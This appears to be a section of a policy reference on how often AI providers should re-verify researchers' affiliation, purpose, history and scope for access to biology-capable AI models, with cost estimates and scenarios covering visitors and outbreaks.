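AI models change much faster than pathogens do. On the Capabilities Index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, the median time between changes in the lead was about seven weeks from February 2024 to June 2026. At that pace, the lead would change about 20 times during a three-year approval. A new leader isn't necessarily more dangerous in biology. A laboratory may use only one provider, but OpenAI alone released three versions of GPT-Rosalind in about six months.

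A more capable model can do more harm if misused, so the best interval between renewals is shorter. But the danger rises on the day the model is released, which could be 11 months before the next renewal, so a review at each hazardous release works better than a shorter interval for everyone.

Providers can also monitor how people use a model that runs on the provider's own servers. The more changes of purpose this monitoring catches, the less often the provider needs to ask users about their purpose. A provider can also suspend an account within minutes, without collecting keys or changing locks. Fast suspension limits the harm once a problem is found and makes monitoring and event reports more valuable, though it doesn't reveal the problem any sooner.

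Government records are harder to replace. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) recommends refusing anyone on the government's published lists of sanctioned people and terrorist organisations, which a provider could search every day. The provider could also pay a company to search court records. If each search had an independent 50 percent chance of finding a given conviction, the best interval would be about 40 percent shorter than if every search found it. But if four fifths of disqualifying changes were in records closed to the provider, the best interval would more than double, because each search would have less to find. Closed records are probably the bigger problem, so a provider has more to gain from finding someone with better access to them than from repeating a search that misses most changes.

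A provider cannot take back what a user has learned. If an approved scientist decided to misuse a model and needed 30 days to get the answers, a yearly renewal on a random date would have about an 8 percent chance of falling within those 30 days, and a three-yearly renewal about 3 percent. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise the scientist's intentions. The formula for the best interval assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it overstates what renewal can prevent in a case like this. Careful checks before access, a narrow scope and monitoring matter more than renewal. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of governance, notes that digital and biological materials are far harder to account for than the fissile material used in nuclear weapons.

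The interval makes no difference for models that people can download freely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent were fully open source.

### Published proposals

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several proposals for controlling access to hazardous AI or biological data. None of the seven discussed here appears to specify how often a provider should recheck someone it has approved.

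The most detailed proposal is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. It sorts tools into four risk levels. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. At the second, a user needs an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. At the third, the user must also give a reason for access, pass a stricter identity check and have some link to the scientific community. At the highest level, the developer verifies a specific project, for example by checking grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

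Users who work through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them, face the checks for one level lower. Carter and Butchello suggest further verification for unusually heavy users, triggered by behaviour rather than a date. They also expect organisations to need staff to verify users "on an ongoing basis", but they give no interval in their framework or recommendations.

Feldman and colleagues would have research institutions vouch for their scientists, much as banks verify customers. They say most researchers would continue without interruption after a "one-time institutional access request". The provider would screen the model's outputs and watch for behaviour that didn't fit the declared research. Someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes but generated sequences resembling viral proteins would face a review, while a vaccine developer could generate similar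 sequences without interruption. Feldman and colleagues deliberately leave "review timelines" to each provider because providers face different threats and have different resources.

Two proposals from 2025 also focus on the initial check. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* suggests identity checks for moderately risky topics, at a one-time cost of under $2 a user, and existing professional certifications for high-risk ones. If those certifications expire, access could be valid for the same period. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends vetting users' identity and trustworthiness, and treats an abrupt change in account activity as a warning sign.

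*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls for guaranteed response times from reviewers and a right of appeal, because researchers can wait months for NIH committees to decide on requests for genetic data. *BioTIER* identifies problems that an expiry date wouldn't solve, including shared credentials and the difficulty of verifying someone's intentions as well as their identity.

A prototype from an April 2026 hackathon comes closest to setting a validity period. *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a digital credential that expires and that an AI provider or DNA company can check each time the researcher uses it. The prototype rejects a credential if its revocation information is more than five minutes old. But the paper doesn't recommend how long a credential should last, and the tests used eight invented applicants.

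*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms, as of September 19, 2026, of ten programmes that give academics access to AI or computing power. Six didn't say how long access lasted. Most of these programmes award credits or ordinary subscriptions rather than less restricted models, so the finding is about academic access in general.

NTI plans to define its risk levels more clearly and help develop a platform to demonstrate managed access. This work would be a good opportunity to test how long access approvals should last.

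### Four options

An approval could have no expiry date and rely on event reports, as OpenAI's published terms for biology research seem to do. Nobody would lose access because of a late form, and the provider would see far more of its users' work than a clearance agency does. Security clearances no longer have a fixed period either, but the government has automated checks to catch an arrest that a holder hides. An AI provider would instead have to trust the holder or employer to report it. Unused approvals would also stay open indefinitely.

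Three years would be easy to defend, because the government has long used that limit for people who work with anthrax and Ebola. Many laboratories that want a less restricted model already plan for that renewal cycle, and their staff could renew their pathogen and AI approvals together. But the agencies chose three years for an FBI search that AI providers can't run, and for pathogens whose danger changes little between renewals. An AI user could work on several projects and see many model updates in that time.

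If approvals lasted one year, a provider would learn of a new employer or project within a year, and unused approvals would lapse. NIH appears to manage yearly reviews of access to genetic data, so universities have some practice with them. But yearly renewal would repeat everyone's background check, although very few people become ineligible in a year. It would still be too slow to respond to a new model or a change of job. Reviewers who saw thousands of unchanged forms might also stop reading them carefully.

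The fourth option is to check each fact on its own schedule. The provider could check facts more often the faster they change, using whichever source has the best information. The main objection is complexity, because laboratories would have more deadlines to meet and a mistake in any of the checks could interrupt someone's work. A provider that can manage only one interval should probably choose a year, because with a longer one a change of project can go unnoticed for too long.

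### A schedule with separate clocks

The following schedule is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

| Fact | When to check | How |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Every 30 days for the most hazardous models, every 90 days for others | Automated query to the institution's login system or staff directory |
| Purpose | Every year | The researcher describes the work, the institution confirms it, and the provider compares it with actual use |
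| Disqualifying history | Every 3 years | Background check arranged by the institution |
| Scope | When a model adds a hazardous capability | The provider and institution decide who needs it, and it stays off until they do |
| Continued need | After 6 months without use | Access expires |

Event reports and monitoring would continue throughout. If the institution no longer listed someone, the provider would quickly suspend that person's access. If a yearly confirmation were late, the provider could move the researcher to a more restricted model instead of cutting them off. A pathogen regulator can't do this, because a scientist is either allowed to handle the virus or not.

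The provider would need to define a hazardous capability before each release, because afterwards it would have a commercial reason to decide that no review was necessary. The definition could cover a model that crosses a threshold in the provider's own safety framework, answers more questions about dangerous pathogens, or becomes able to run laboratory equipment. An outside body should also be able to demand a review.

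The formula for the best interval gives a rough test of the first three clocks. The figures below are assumptions, except for the $240 price of an SRA.

| Fact | Share of users who change in a year | Cost of a check | Expected harm from a year unnoticed | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 15% | $1 | $535 | About 58 days |
| Purpose | 30%, half of which monitoring catches | $36 | $535 | About 11 months |
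| Disqualifying history | 0.5% | $240 | $10,700 | About 3 years |

The harm from an unnoticed change of employer or project is set at a twentieth of the harm from an unnoticed disqualification, because most people who change jobs or projects remain suitable. If every harm figure were 100 times higher, each interval would be a tenth as long, at about six days, five weeks and three and a half months. The intervals would still differ widely from one another, but the proposed schedule would be far too slow. For a model that dangerous, the provider should give access to fewer people and approve individual projects, because few laboratories could cope with background checks every few months.

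### The virologist under each option

Suppose the virologist from the earlier examples gets access to an AI model through her university, and in month 14 the provider releases a model with a new hazardous capability. The table shows when the provider would review each change if nobody reported anything and monitoring raised no alarm. It assumes one-year and three-year renewals recheck every fact, including criminal records.

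| Change | No expiry | 3 years | 1 year | Separate clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employer, month 4 | Never | Month 36 | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| New project, month 10 | Never | Month 36 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
| More hazardous model, month 14 | Never | Month 36 | Month 24 | Month 14, before she can use it |
| Indictment, month 20 | Never | Month 36 | Month 24 | Month 36 |

With a separate interval for each check, the 90-day check in month 6 shows that she has left the university, and the provider suspends her access. The biotechnology company then sponsors her and describes her work, so the next yearly confirmation is due in month 18. But in month 14 the company has to explain why she needs the new model, which reveals the project she began four months earlier. A one-year period would have revealed the project slightly sooner, but only because she started it just before a renewal.

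The indictment is the weak point, because her background check from month 0 carries over to the company and the next one comes 16 months after she is charged. Checking everyone yearly would cut that delay to four months but triple the number of background checks. An automated alert for new criminal charges would be better if a provider or institution could lawfully get one. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the federal government could vet researchers who want access to the riskiest models. That might solve this problem, but they say federal vetting is probably the hardest part of their plan to implement.

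The provider would also have to decide whether a fraud charge should end her access. The charge disqualifies her from handling select agents, but it is weak evidence of whether she would help someone make a weapon.

### The load for 100,000 users

A programme with 100,000 users would be about 11 times the size of the select agent programme. If each renewal took the holder, institution and provider a combined hour, renewing everyone yearly would take 100,000 hours a year, or about 55 full-time staff. Renewing every three years would take about 33,000 hours a year, or about 18 staff.

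Separate clocks would take about as long as yearly renewal, under the assumptions in this table.

| Check | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 15 minutes for most users, an hour for the 30% whose work has changed | 47,500 |
| Disqualifying history | An hour for a third of users | 33,300 |
| Affiliation | Half an hour for the 15% who change employer | 7,500 |
| Scope | 2 reviews a year, 3 hours each, at 2,000 organisations | 12,000 |
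| Total | | About 100,000 |

The schedule therefore wouldn't save much time, but more of the time spent would go to people whose circumstances had changed. It could save money, because background checks at $240 each would cost $8 million a year if done every three years, compared with $24 million if done at every yearly renewal.

The table leaves out false alarms. Checking 100,000 people every 90 days takes about 400,000 automated queries a year, and checking them every 30 days takes about 1.2 million. If 1 percent of queries wrongly showed that someone had left, there would be about 4,000 false alarms with 90-day checks or 12,000 with 30-day checks, compared with 15,000 real departures. The provider should therefore repeat the query and contact the institution before suspending anyone, unless it has another reason for concern. If this took two or three days, it would add little to the average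 staleness of 15 to 45 days.

### A small academic laboratory

Under the same assumptions, a laboratory with one professor and five students and postdocs would spend about 11 hours a year on the schedule, compared with six for yearly renewal. More than half of the 11 hours would go on scope reviews, because a review takes three hours whether an organisation has six users or 50. Small laboratories could avoid much of this work if their university or a shared platform did one review for all of them. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for such platforms, partly because developers at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover would struggle to verify users consistently.

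The university may be the bigger obstacle. Lavinda, a chemist, had received a 25-seat AI workspace for her research team. Her university required a review of even free AI products, so she asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. An automated system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had received no substantive answer. This is one researcher's account of one request, and the university may have been considering it, but a laboratory could face similar delays if it needed a signature every time a model improved.

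A laboratory shouldn't lose the access it already has because its university is slow to respond. The old model should stay available during a scope review, and the provider should give the university a named contact and a deadline. The professor could confirm everyone's purpose on one form, on the same date each year. If the university still doesn't answer, the provider could accept other evidence, such as a current grant.

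Researchers without an institution have a harder time getting access at all, a complaint that also appears in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* on OpenAI's forum. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor independent researchers if it vetted and supervised them. The institution's standing with providers would suffer if those researchers misused the model, so many institutions might refuse to sponsor a stranger.

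### A visiting scientist

If a scientist from abroad joins an American laboratory for three months, a yearly confirmation would come long after the visit, so access should end on the visitor's last day unless the host extends it. The host would sponsor the visitor and describe the project at the start, and the provider would check the visitor's affiliation every 30 days in case the visitor left early.

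The background check is harder. For select agents, a foreign visitor must be in the United States with a valid visa before the FBI can begin an SRA, and the check could use up much of a three-month stay. An AI provider could start its check before the visitor travelled, but might not be able to search criminal records in the visitor's home country. A recent check by the home institution could help, and a digital credential like Chew's might let the host rely on that check without receiving the visitor's whole file. If nobody could provide a reliable check, the provider could limit the visitor to a more restricted model or to one project. The host would also need to find out whether sharing the technology required an export licence.

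Monitoring also has to allow for the visit. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* suggests watching for suspicious downloads in the week before someone leaves an employer, and for access from an unexpected country. A visitor who saves a month's work before flying home, then logs in from there to finish a paper, would trigger both alerts. The provider could prevent some of these false alerts by recording the visit's end date and the visitor's home country in advance.

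### An outbreak

When a new virus begins to spread, laboratories may need a less restricted model within days. At that point, how quickly they first get approval matters more than how long the approval lasts. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, faces this problem with an AI system it is building for pandemic preparedness. CEPI wants clear, objective criteria set in advance so that responsible users anywhere in the world can get the data and tools they need.

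A provider could approve public health laboratories before an outbreak. But under the proposed schedule, a laboratory that needed the model only in emergencies would lose access after six months without using it. These laboratories should instead have a dormant approval. Their accounts would stay off, and the provider could turn them on after a new affiliation check and a short statement of purpose.

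If an approved institution vouched for them, new applicants could receive 30 days of provisional access limited to questions about the outbreak virus. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would remove its proposed restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Lifting every restriction would be riskier for an AI model, because users could apply what they learned about one virus to another.

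The provider could also postpone renewals to spare scientists the paperwork during the emergency. In a programme of 100,000 users, a 90-day pause would delay about 25,000 purpose confirmations and 8,000 background checks. The pause would need a fixed end date, and the provider would have to spread the overdue work over several months to avoid a backlog like the one for security clearances in 2018. Affiliation checks should continue, since they take researchers almost no time.

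During an outbreak, monitoring would be less reliable just when the provider was admitting people fastest, because thousands of users would be asking about the same dangerous virus and an attacker's questions would stand out less. The provider should therefore assign more human reviewers to new accounts, even while it postpones routine renewals for established ones.
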